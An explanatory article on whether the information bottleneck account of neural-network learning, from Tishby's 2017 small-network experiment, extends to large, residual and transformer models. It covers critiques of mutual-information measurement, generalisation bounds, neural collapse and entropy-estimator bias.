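# Does the information bottleneck account of learning extend from small networks to large, recurrent and transformer models?

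## The information bottleneck and the small-network result

The information bottleneck is a method from information theory for summarising one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced it in 1999 as a general approach to data compression. From 2015 Tishby and his students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem also proposed it as an account of how artificial neural networks learn. On this account, a network in training first fits its targets and then discards the information about its inputs that it does not need, which allows it to generalise, or perform well on examples outside its training set. The experiment that made the account famous used a network of a few dozen units. Networks in practical use are many orders of magnitude larger and have other designs, such as convolutional networks, used mostly for images;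 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time; and transformers, the basis of current language models. Researchers disagree about whether the account holds for any of these, partly because of how its terms are defined.

### Entropy, mutual information and the objective

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify the value of a random variable. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Three tosses of a fair coin have eight equally likely outcomes, so their entropy is 3 bits.

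Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B), where H(A|B) is the average entropy left in A once B is known. Let X be the string of three tosses and Y the result of the first toss. X determines Y, so I(X;Y) = H(Y) = 1 bit. The other two bits of X provide no information about Y.

Now suppose that a summary T has to stand in for X. The information bottleneck is the problem of finding a T that keeps as little as possible about X for a given amount kept about Y. The usual way to pose it is to minimise

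I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β is a positive number that acts as an exchange rate: it fixes how many bits about X one is willing to store for each bit about Y. For the coin tosses the arithmetic is short.

| Summary T | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 2 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three tosses | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First two tosses | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| First toss | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
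| Third toss | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 2, the best summary is the first toss alone. At β = 0.5, information about Y has too little weight to justify keeping even that toss, so the best summary is empty.

An information plane plots I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical axis, with each possible summary T as a point. The bottleneck frontier is the curve of the highest I(T;Y) attainable at each value of I(X;T). In the coin example, the frontier rises in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and is then flat, because once T contains the first toss, nothing else about X helps predict Y. Summaries with some randomness lie on the sloping part. For example, a T that equals the first toss half the time and is blank otherwise has half a bit of information about X and half a bit about Y. Where Y depends on X in a noisier way, the frontier bends gradually.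 Its slope at any point is 1/β, so a small β selects a summary near the origin and a large β selects one far out, where extra detail about X adds very little information about Y.

*Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Shwartz-Ziv's (2022) doctoral thesis under Tishby, sets out two general facts that limit what T can do. The first is the data-processing inequality. A variable computed from X alone, even with added randomness, cannot contain more information about Y than X does, so I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). The second is that reversible relabelling does not change mutual information. Shrinking every value of T a thousandfold, or scrambling the values by a rule that can be undone, leaves I(X;T) and I(T;Y) unchanged. This matters much more for networks than in the coin example, because most of what happens to a signal in a network is stretching, shrinking and mixing.

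### Where the method came from

Rate–distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression, gives the smallest number of bits that can describe a signal at a given level of distortion, but someone must first define distortion. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) argues that nobody knows enough about hearing to do this correctly for speech. It proposes using a second variable, Y, to determine which information in the signal is relevant. A transcript has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave it came from, so if Y is the words spoken, a good summary can drop most of the wave. If Y is the speaker's identity, a different part of the wave is relevant.

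They also derived the form that an optimal summary must take:

p(t|x) = p(t) / Z(x,β) · exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]).

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. An input x is assigned to the summary value t with high probability when x and t lead to nearly the same prediction of Y. So the optimal summary groups inputs by what they predict, even if they look different, and β controls how fine the grouping is. Since p(y|t) depends on the grouping, one has to guess a solution, recompute each part from the others and repeat. This procedure converges, but different starting guesses can lead to different answers.

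Solving the information bottleneck problem also requires the full joint distribution of X and Y. In *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) write that the problem seems impossible to solve for complicated distributions, even numerically, and is harder still with only samples. The early applications were therefore small in scale: clustering words by meaning, sorting documents and analysing the signals of nerve cells. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy also trace the same optimisation problem to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who used it for another purpose.

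### The 2015 proposal

A feedforward neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a fixed curve called the activation function. Training adjusts the weights. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, observed that such a network is a chain of summaries. Write T₁, T₂ and so on for the representations in successive layers, a representation being the activations of a layer treated as a random variable. Each depends on X only through the one before, so the data-processing inequality applies at every step:

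I(X;Y) ≥ I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y) ≥ …
H(X) ≥ I(X;T₁) ≥ I(X;T₂) ≥ …

Once a layer loses information about the label, later layers cannot recover it. Each layer's position in the information plane shows how far it lies below the frontier. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that the layers of a good network lie close to the frontier. They drew a hypothetical path for the layers of a typical network but took no measurements.

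Tishby and Zaslavsky used an earlier theorem by Shamir, Sabato and Tishby to argue that compression should help a network generalise. If T can take K different values, there are |𝒴| classes and the training set has n examples, the error in estimating I(T;Y) from the training data is at most of order K|𝒴|/√n. Tishby and Zaslavsky replaced K with an effective number of values, 2 to the power I(X;T). Each bit removed from I(X;T) would then halve the bound, as would quadrupling the training set. They concluded: "Compression is thus necessary for generalization."

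The conclusion is stronger than the argument justifies. The theorem supports only the claim that compression would be *sufficient* for a certain worst-case guarantee, a limit on how large the generalisation error can be. When I(X;T) is large, the bound becomes useless, but a network with an uncompressed representation may still generalise well for reasons that the bound does not capture.

Tishby and Zaslavsky also saw no reason to think that existing training methods would reach the optimum. They expected that getting close to it would require some randomness in the mapping between layers, and they called for new algorithms designed for the purpose.

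### The 2017 experiment

Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) were less cautious. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, they reported that ordinary training moves layers towards the frontier without a special algorithm.

Their artificial task used as inputs all 2¹² = 4,096 strings of twelve binary digits, each equally likely. The label was 0 or 1, and the probability that it was 1 was a logistic function of a spherically symmetric quantity computed from the input. The experimenters therefore knew the joint distribution of the input X and the label Y completely, which the bottleneck method requires and which nobody knows for photographs or text.

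The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Its activation function was the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. (A figure caption in the same paper gives slightly different widths, 12-10-8-6-4-2-1, but the difference is minor. The 282 connections reported in Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* fit the caption, since the widths in the text would make 263. But Saxe, Bansal, Dapello and colleagues (2018), who reran the experiment with the original code in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, give 12-10-7-5-4-3-2.) The network was trained by stochastic gradient descent. Each step of this method draws a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient, which is the direction in which the error on that batch increases fastest, and moves the weights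 slightly in the opposite direction. One pass through the training set is an epoch.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby placed each layer in the information plane by binning its activations, which means rounding each one into one of 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1. A layer of five units then has 30⁵ possible cells, about 24 million, and they counted how many of the 4,096 inputs landed in each. The network is deterministic (the same input always gives the same activations), so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) is the entropy of the binned activations. I(X;T) is 12 bits, the maximum, if every input has a cell to itself, and 1 bit if half the inputs share one cell and the other half share another. A similar count within each label gives I(T;Y).

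Activations are rounded only to measure I(X;T), which would otherwise be infinite for continuous inputs. The network itself does not round them during or after training.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged the layers' paths over 50 runs and saw two phases. In the fitting phase, I(T;Y) rose quickly as the network learned the labels, and I(X;T) rose with it. The compression phase began around epoch 350 and took up most of the training. During this phase, I(X;T) fell slowly while the layers stayed informative about Y. The compression was surprising because the training objective rewarded only predicting the labels, not discarding information about the input.

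They also trained six networks with one to six hidden layers. The first hidden layer had 12 units, and each later one had two fewer than the layer before it. Extra layers sped up both phases. The last hidden layer of the deepest network reached an I(T;Y) of about 0.7 bits after some 400 epochs, which the network with a single hidden layer never reached. In all six networks, though, the layers nearest the input hardly moved from the top right-hand corner of the plane, where a layer keeps all the information about X and Y. Compression occurred in the later, narrower layers, which is a reason for caution in extending the result to layers with thousands of units.

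Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby ran this experiment on their own synthetic data, though some later authors describe it as an experiment on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020), a review of such studies, lists the data correctly. The 2017 paper used MNIST only to look at the statistics of gradients. The confusion may come from a September 2017 report in Quanta Magazine that the pair had since trained networks of 330,000 connections on MNIST and had seen the same two phases, with a sharper transition between them. Based on those runs, which were not in the paper, Tishby told the magazine that he was "completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon".

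### The explanation by noise

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby looked to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent to explain why a network compresses even though its training objective doesn't require it. For each layer, they compared the average gradient with its variation across samples. Early in training the average was much larger, so the weights drifted steadily in one direction. Around epoch 350, the ratio of average to variation dropped abruptly. By then the network had fitted most of the training data, so little systematic error remained and random differences between samples dominated. The weights began to diffuse randomly, and the network turned from fitting to compression at about the same epoch.

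As an informal illustration, suppose a network is trained on photographs of dogs, some of which happen to have houses in the background. The network may pick up the link between dogs and houses from one batch and lose it in the next. Over many batches, such accidental links disappear, while the link between dogs and the label "dog" remains.

Formally, diffusing weights settle into the most random state available under the constraint that training error stays small. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby took this to mean that H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the layer is known, grows as large as it can. Since I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T) and H(X) is fixed, I(X;T) must then fall. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy note that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's paper contains no rigorous derivation of this. The step from weights to inputs is weak because diffusion spreads out the distribution of weights over many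 possible training runs, and it does not obviously follow that more inputs become compatible with a given set of activations within a single trained network.

### Four claims

The 2017 paper is often cited as if it made one claim. It made at least four, with support of very different quality.

Saxe and colleagues used the original code and also found that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, so the observation is reproducible. It is still unclear whether the two phases depend on this network, this task and this way of measuring.

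There is much less evidence that compression causes good generalisation. The network got better at labelling new data during the compression phase, but many other things also change over thousands of training steps. In 2020, Goldfeld and Polyanskiy knew of no rigorous connection between the binned I(X;T) and the error on new data. Unlike Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, they also declined to equate a high I(T;Y) with good generalisation.

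The evidence that gradient noise causes compression is a coincidence in time and the heuristic argument about diffusion. Full-batch gradient descent provides a clean test of the claim because it computes each step from the entire training set and so has no sampling noise. If the claim is correct, a network trained this way should not compress.

The remaining claim is that the layers end up on or very near the bottleneck frontier, each at its own value of β, and that their groupings of the inputs satisfy the 1999 equations. This is the most ambitious of the four claims and the most tied to the toy setting. Drawing the frontier requires knowing the joint distribution of X and Y, and each layer's position relative to it is calculated from rounded activations.

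These claims can fail separately. A network might compress for a reason unrelated to noise, or generalise without compressing. Saxe and colleagues tested the claims about phases, generalisation and noise one by one and concluded that none of them holds in general.

The reception was nevertheless warm. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, wrote to Tishby that the idea might be the answer to "a really major puzzle". By 2018 Tishby was explicitly claiming, in the abstract of his conference talk *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, that "large-scale layered networks" reach the optimal trade-off layer by layer, provided the problem is "successively refineable". This means roughly that one can reach a fine description by adding detail to a coarse one with nothing wasted. Tishby had also told Quanta that the theory suits tasks such as vision and speech,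 where one can remove noise from the input without harm, but not problems such as code-breaking, where every digit matters.

### What an extension has to show

Extending the result from a small network with 4,096 bit strings as inputs to a large model requires answering four questions in order, because failing at one makes the later ones hard even to state.

1. Is the quantity defined? I(X;T) has to be finite, and it has to change when the weights change, or there is no path to trace. Someone also has to say what X and Y are. For a classifier of images this is easy. A language model predicts every word of a text from the words before it, and there one has to choose.

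2. Can anyone measure it? Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby could run through every possible input. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and even if each were only black or white there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, of which the data set holds 60,000. Beyond toy problems one depends on an estimator, a procedure that computes an approximate value from samples, and the estimator brings assumptions of its own.

3. Does the pattern appear? The claim is specific: I(X;T) falls after the network has fitted its targets, I(T;Y) does not fall with it, and this happens under the kind of training that people really use. A rise in I(T;Y) alone shows only that the network learned something.

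4. Does compression explain generalisation? It is not enough for the two to occur together. Among networks that fit their training data equally well, those that compress more should do better on new data, and a change that strengthens or prevents compression should move the test results accordingly.

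## Mathematical results on deterministic, residual and noisy networks

Most trained networks are deterministic, and for a deterministic network one can often work out I(X;T) without an experiment. It is infinite for continuous inputs and most common activation functions, and for discrete inputs it nearly always equals H(X), whatever the weights. In either case I(X;T) cannot fall during training, so the decrease measured in the 2017 experiment must have been in some other quantity.

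### Continuous inputs

A simple example is a network with a single unit, whose input X is a random number, uniform between −1 and 1, and whose activation is T = tanh(wX), where w is a positive weight. Since tanh is strictly increasing, each input gives a different activation, so X can be calculated exactly from the exact value of T. X has infinitely many binary digits, each worth one bit, so T provides infinitely many bits about X. This is true however small w is. With w = 0.001, all the activations lie within 0.001 of zero, but X can still be recovered exactly because the information about it is in later digits of T.

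Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proved this for feedforward networks in general. They showed that I(X;T) is infinite in every layer for almost every choice of weights, with the exceptions having zero volume in the space of possible weights. The theorem holds when the input distribution has a continuous part and the activation function either has a positive slope everywhere or is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches and shrinks distances only by factors within fixed limits. Tanh and the sigmoid, a similar curve that runs from 0 to 1, have a positive slope everywhere. The leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small factor, is bi-Lipschitz.

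The theorem holds for networks of any depth and width, including large ones. It applies even to a layer with one unit, because that unit outputs a real number, which can have infinitely many digits. The activation function matters more than depth or width. An ordinary ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so whole ranges of inputs can produce the same activation, and I(X;T) is finite for some weights.

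An estimator applied to samples from such a network still gives a finite number. Amjad and Geiger point out that this number depends on the estimator and the data set, since the true value is infinite throughout.

### Discrete inputs

In the 2017 experiment, H(X) was 12 bits, so I(X;T) was finite. It was also constant, because if different inputs always produce different activations, T is only a relabelling of X and I(X;T) = H(X).

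Collisions between inputs are possible but extremely rare. A unit in the first layer gives two inputs x and x′ the same weighted sum only if w·(x − x′) is exactly zero. The weights that satisfy this equation have zero volume in the space of possible weights, and because there are finitely many pairs of inputs, the weights that cause a collision for any pair also have zero volume. A strictly increasing activation function keeps the sums distinct, and the argument repeats at the next layer. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that the 2017 network had I(X;T) = 12 bits in every layer at every epoch. When they repeated the measurement with progressively smaller bins, the curves flattened at that value.

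The same applies whenever one treats a data set as the full list of possible inputs. For the 60,000 images of MNIST, I(X;T) would be log₂ 60,000, or about 15.9 bits. I(T;Y) is also constant, at I(X;Y), so neither the fitting phase nor the compression phase appears, and every layer stays at one point of the information plane throughout training. ReLU layers can merge some inputs, in which case I(X;T) jumps when two inputs merge or separate and is constant in between.

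Text is discrete, so the discrete case is the one that matters for language models. Amjad and Geiger's theorem does not cover transformers, because some of their parts are not one-to-one on continuous vectors. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales each vector to a standard size and so loses its original length. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) instead considers the map from prompts to hidden states, where the number of prompts up to any given length is finite. It shows that this map is one-to-one even though some of its components are not. The hidden states therefore preserve the whole prompt, and I(X;T) = H(X), as in the small network.

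### What binned estimates measure

The one-unit network shows how binning affects an infinite quantity. One can divide the range from −1 to 1 into equal bins and calculate the entropy of the binned T, in bits, for three values of the weight.

| Weight w | 4 bins | 30 bins | 1,000 bins | True I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 8.8 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 9.6 | infinite |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.5 | infinite |

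The entropy grows along each row as the number of bins increases. Once the bins are fine enough, each doubling of the number of bins adds about one bit, without limit. In each column, the entropy rises and then falls as w increases. At w = 0.5 the activations cluster around zero, at w = 1.1 they spread over most of the range, and at w = 10 tanh pushes most of them close to −1 or 1, where they share the outermost bins. Weights often grow during training, so the binned I(X;T) of a single unit could rise and then fall even though the unit neither gained nor lost information about X.

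Geometric compression is the clustering or shrinking of activations in space. It can lower binned estimates of I(X;T) without removing any information. Geiger illustrates this with 512 data points in four equally common classes, each forming a cluster in a two-dimensional layer. If every point has its own bin, the estimate is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If the bins are wider than the gaps within a cluster but narrower than the gaps between clusters, the estimate is small, as little as 2 bits if each cluster falls into its own bin. If one bin covers all the clusters, the estimate is zero. Shrinking the activations has the same effect as widening the bins.

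This sensitivity to geometry has some value. True mutual information does not depend on how the activations are arranged, and Amjad and Geiger constructed pairs of networks with identical I(X;T) and I(T;Y) in which one representation allows a simple threshold to separate the classes and the other needs a complicated rule. A binned estimate can distinguish such networks, but it can also respond to irrelevant changes in scale. In a ReLU network, dividing a layer's activations by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, yet bins of fixed width would show compression.

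### Adding noise to the activations

A more principled remedy is to change the network so that I(X;T) becomes finite. Goldfeld and colleagues did this by adding independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to the output of every hidden unit, both in training and in use. Two inputs then remain distinguishable only if their activations lie more than a few σ apart. With this noise, I(X;T) depends on the weights and obeys the data-processing inequality. It is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters of activations that remain distinguishable.

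Their smallest example has one tanh unit, noise with σ = 0.01, and four inputs: −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The weight starts at zero, so all four activations coincide and I(X;T) is zero. As the weight grows, the activations separate and I(X;T) rises. Later the three activations of the first class approach the lower limit of tanh and merge again, and I(X;T) drops in two steps, around epochs 1,000 and 10,000. Here the compression is real, because the noise makes the merged inputs indistinguishable.

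Goldfeld and colleagues also trained the 2017 network with σ = 0.005. In its fifth layer, I(X;T) rose until about epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80, as inputs of the same class clustered and the tanh units pushed the clusters into opposite corners. They then added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stopped the units from saturating. The clusters did not form, and almost all the compression vanished. A version with purely linear units also compressed, so clustering does not require saturation. In each case the binned entropy rose and fell with I(X;T), although its values were different. The curves reported in 2017 as mutual information had therefore tracked clustering, a real change in the network.

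In the same runs, the network that did not compress classified 98% of test examples correctly, and the one that did compress classified 97% correctly. In the compressing network, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200, while layers 4 and 5 were still compressing. These results come from two small networks, and the penalty may have improved generalisation in another way, but they show that a network could generalise without compressing on the task where Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby first reported compression.

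With added noise, whether compression appears depends on σ. In the one-unit example with larger noise, the three inputs of the first class are never distinguishable, so I(X;T) does not fall when they merge. It only rises, as the two classes separate. The unit learns in the same way at both noise levels, but only the smaller one produces a compression phase. Similarly, when σ was 0.01 instead of 0.005 in the 2017 network, the units still saturated and the activations still clustered, but compression was very mild.

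Performance does not determine a unique value of σ either. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues counted an average of 50 validation errors without noise, 50 at σ = 0.05, 51 at σ = 0.1 and 86 at σ = 0.2. They recommend choosing the σ that gives the best results on held-out data, but acknowledge sometimes using larger values because smaller ones require more samples. The noisy quantity is defined for any layer type and width, but the number of samples needed to estimate it grows exponentially with the number of units.

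### When the label is a function of the input

The bottleneck frontier can be uninformative even when I(X;T) is finite. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, studied the case where X determines Y, as when every photograph has one correct label. The frontier then always has the same shape as for the coin tosses, a sloping line that turns flat at I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = H(Y).

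The first consequence is that changing β, which should select a point on the frontier, cannot produce intermediate degrees of compression here. Every finite β above 1 selects the corner, every β below 1 selects the empty summary, and at β = 1 all points on the sloping line are equally good. Kolchinsky and colleagues proposed minimising I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y) instead, which gives each β its own point on the slope. On MNIST, with a noisy layer of two units as the bottleneck, the usual objective produced only three kinds of solution: uncompressed, one cluster per digit, or a single cluster for everything. The squared version also produced solutions with six and three clusters.

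Solutions on the frontier can also be useless. As in the coin example, a T that copies the label only some of the time lies on the sloping line, yet it groups nothing by similarity. The three-cluster solution on MNIST was little better. It put 1 and 7 in separate clusters and the other eight digits in a third, and other runs grouped the digits differently. Evidence that a layer lies on the frontier would therefore not show that it computes a meaningful summary.

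The third consequence contradicts the claim that each layer settles at its own trade-off between compression and prediction. If a network classifies every training example correctly, its last hidden layer must have I(T;Y) = H(Y), the maximum. By the data-processing inequality, no earlier layer can have less, so all the layers lie on the flat part of the frontier and can differ only in I(X;T). This does not apply to the 2017 task, because its labels were random given the input.

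These results depend on the labels, not the size of the network, but large networks meet the conditions more often because they commonly fit their training data perfectly. If the labels are only slightly noisy, the same conclusions hold approximately. In text, many words can follow a given phrase, so X does not determine Y in the language as a whole, but a long passage that occurs once in the training data has only one recorded continuation.

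### Residual connections

Deep networks now commonly have residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. Given an input x, the block computes x + F(x), where F is the function its layers compute. A transformer is a chain of such blocks, and the running sum passed along the chain is called the residual stream.

This design makes it easy to preserve information. If two different inputs x and x′ gave the same output, then x + F(x) = x′ + F(x′), so F(x′) − F(x) = x − x′, which means that F left the two points the same distance apart. This is impossible if F always shrinks the distance between points by at least some fixed factor, and the block is then invertible. We can recover x from the output y by starting with the guess x = y and repeatedly replacing it with y − F(x), which converges to the input. A chain of invertible blocks is also invertible, so a hundred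 of them need not discard any information.

Ordinary training does not force F to shrink distances, and a block in which F(x) = −x would erase its input entirely. Residual connections therefore allow a network to keep all its input but do not guarantee that it will. The argument also holds only if a block's input and output are the same size.

Alomrani (2021), in *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications*, objects that residual connections break the chain in which each layer depends on X only through the layer before, so that hidden layers are no longer bottlenecks. This is true of the layers inside F, which information can bypass, but not of the sum x + F(x), through which everything has to pass. Kolchinsky and colleagues note that their analysis still applies if T is chosen to be a group of units that nothing bypasses. Alomrani's other point is harder to answer.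 Some architectures are invertible by design, so I(X;T) is the same in all their layers whatever the weights, yet they performed as well as the best conventional networks on standard benchmarks. The loss of information that classification requires can happen at the final step, when the network picks a class.

Large transformers seem to keep information about their input that the task does not require. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three vision-language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters whether a particular object was in an image. They then trained linear classifiers on the residual stream. The classifiers recovered the colours and number of background objects, which the question had not mentioned, with nearly perfect accuracy. This does not show that the models use the information, but a network that had compressed its input down to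 the answer would not contain it.

### Compression and the generalisation bound

The 2015 argument that compression is necessary for generalisation relied on a bound that grows with 2 to the power I(X;T). Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, explain why a later version of that bound, which Shwartz-Ziv and others conjectured in 2019, fails in practice. The later bound assumes that the encoder, the part of the network that turns X into T, doesn't depend on the training data. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues had found a counterexample for encoders learned from that data. The problem is clear if the encoder is a lookup table that stores every training input with its label, outputs that label when it sees the input again, and outputs 0 for everything else. With two classes, T would contain at most one bit about X, yet the network would be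 useless on new data despite classifying the training set perfectly.

Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound that allows for this. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the gap between the error on new data and the error on the training data is at most

√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n].

Here n is the number of training examples. I(X;T|Y) equals I(X;T) − I(T;Y), the information about the input that is irrelevant to the label. I(φ;S) measures how much the encoder φ depends on the particular training set S, and it is very large for the lookup table. The bound grows with the square root of the irrelevant information instead of exponentially, and one can use whichever layer makes the bound smallest.

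The proof assumes independent training examples, a bounded loss, and finite sets of possible inputs and encoders, but no particular architecture or network size. Kawaguchi and colleagues justify the finite sets by the finite precision of computers. However, if a deterministic network maps its inputs one-to-one, I(X;T|Y) equals H(X|Y) whatever the weights, so this term cannot explain why one such network generalises better than another. An extension of the theorem allows binned values but adds a term for the largest change that rounding can make to the loss. Wider bins reduce the information term but increase the rounding term, so widening the bins cannot improve the bound indefinitely.

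Kawaguchi and colleagues state that compression is one way to control the generalisation gap but not a necessary one. They also trained 540 residual networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and compared the gap in loss with noise-based estimates of these quantities. The smallest I(X;T) of any layer had a correlation of 0.72 with the gap. A combined measure, which adds the encoder's dependence on the data to I(X;T|Y), had a correlation of 0.85. Its advantage is less clear in rank correlation, where it reached 0.86 and I(X;T) averaged over layers reached 0.85. These are correlations among networks with different training settings, and the study did not vary compression alone to test whether the gap changed.

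### Neural collapse and the second phase

Neural collapse is the late-training tendency of last-layer activations to gather at one point per class. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, used it to derive a compression phase. They add Gaussian noise to the last hidden layer and rescale the layer so that its longest activation vector has length 1. Let V be the within-class variance, the average squared distance between an activation and the mean of its class. Then

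I(X;T) − I(T;Y) ≤ V / (2σ²),

in natural units of information, each worth about 1.44 bits. The proof uses the fact that, for a given variance, no distribution has more entropy than a Gaussian. As each class contracts towards a point, V approaches zero and the irrelevant information has to disappear.

This inequality holds for any network, large or small, that produces a vector before its final classifier. The limit also depends on the noise level. With V = 0.01, it is about 0.7 bits at σ = 0.1 and about 72 bits at σ = 0.01, so the same network could be well on its way to neural collapse when judged at the higher noise level yet hardly constrained at the lower one.

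A further theorem, by Sakamoto and Sato, limits how long fitting and compression take under full-batch gradient descent. Let η be the step size and λ the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The training loss becomes small within a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and the variance of the training activations within a number proportional to 1/(λη). With λ = 0.01, the second period is about a hundred times longer, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both are upper limits, so the theorem does not rule out the variance shrinking much sooner. If the variance does take that long to shrink, the difference would explain why compression comes so long after fitting, without the gradient noise that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby relied on.

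Unlike the inequality, the timing result depends heavily on architecture. The first layer must have at least as many units as there are training examples, the layers after the second must not get wider, and the slope of the activation function must stay above a positive minimum. The 2017 network did not meet the first or last condition, because its layers were tiny and the slope of tanh falls towards zero. It also had no weight decay. The theorem therefore does not explain the experiment that prompted it, and it does not cover transformers, whose attention layers have a different form. Extending the result to new inputs adds an error term that shrinks with more examples per class but grows with the product of the layers' weight norms, which can be large in deep networks.

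In experiments on MNIST with three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, both the contraction of the classes and the fall in estimated irrelevant information happened earlier when weight decay was stronger. Some estimates were negative, which true mutual information cannot be, so only their trend is informative. A second measure of statistical dependence showed the same trend.

Test accuracy in these runs improved as the classes contracted, long after the network had fitted its training data, a delay known as grokking. A concurrent study by Han and colleagues found that neural collapse came before generalisation and so could not fully explain it. Sakamoto and Sato reply that the study's measure combines the separation of the class means, which happens during fitting, with the contraction within each class, which happens later. They argue that only the contraction coincides with better performance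 on new data.

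## Why mutual information is harder to measure in larger networks

Adding noise or rounding the activations makes I(X;T) finite and lets it change during training, but outside toy problems researchers still have to estimate it from a sample of inputs. Without strong assumptions about the data, the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows so fast with layer width that no data set is large enough for a layer of ordinary size.

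### Counting activation patterns

The simplest estimator is the plug-in estimator. For a layer whose units each output 0 or 1, one runs the network on N inputs, counts how often each activation pattern occurs, divides by N, and uses these frequencies in place of the true probabilities in the entropy formula. In a deterministic network I(X;T) = H(T), so the result also estimates I(X;T). Binned activations work the same way, with bin numbers in place of zeros and ones.

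With N inputs, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits, which it reaches when every input produces a different pattern. For 10,000 inputs, this ceiling is 13.3 bits. A layer of 20 independent units, each active half the time, has an entropy of 20 bits and about a million possible patterns. Ten thousand samples from it would contain only about 48 pairs with the same pattern, so the estimate would be 13.28 bits. For a layer of 1,000 such units, with an entropy of 1,000 bits, the estimate would be 13.29 bits. If training reduced the information in a layer from 1,000 bits to 20, the estimate would fall by only about 0.01 bits.

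The plug-in estimate of I(T;Y) fails in the opposite direction. If every pattern occurs only once, each occurs with only one label and so seems to determine it. With ten equally common classes, the estimate is then 3.3 bits, the maximum, even for an untrained network, so the fitting phase disappears from the estimates along with the compression phase.

An estimate that falls well below the ceiling is more informative. If the estimate of I(X;T) drops from 13.3 bits to 3.3, the layer has probably lost at least ten bits, though the exact loss is unknown. The plug-in estimator tends to give values that are too low, and the true starting value may have been much higher than 13.3 bits.

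Treating the data set as the complete list of possible inputs avoids sampling error. The ceiling on the mutual information estimate is then the true input entropy, H(X), but the result no longer applies to inputs outside the data set.

### How many samples are enough

If there are k possible patterns and the number of samples, N, is much larger than k, the plug-in estimate of entropy is too low by about (k − 1)/2N nats on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits). *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives this by adding up the effect of chance fluctuations in each pattern's frequency. A pattern with probability p contributes (1 − p)/2N, which sums to (k − 1)/2N over all k patterns.

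*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) gives an upper limit that holds for any N: the average shortfall is at most ln(1 + (k − 1)/N) nats. For 10,000 samples, the two formulas give these values in bits:

| Binary units | Possible patterns k | Approximate shortfall | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
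| 20 | 1,048,576 | 75.6 (formula invalid) | 6.73 |

The approximation fails for 20 units, whose entropy is at most 20 bits. The upper limit is still accurate for them, since the 20 independent units above had a shortfall of 6.72 bits.

The Miller–Madow correction adds (k − 1)/2N back to the estimate, but it helps only where the approximation is good. According to *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014), both this correction and the jackknife, another standard way to reduce bias, require N to be much larger than k.

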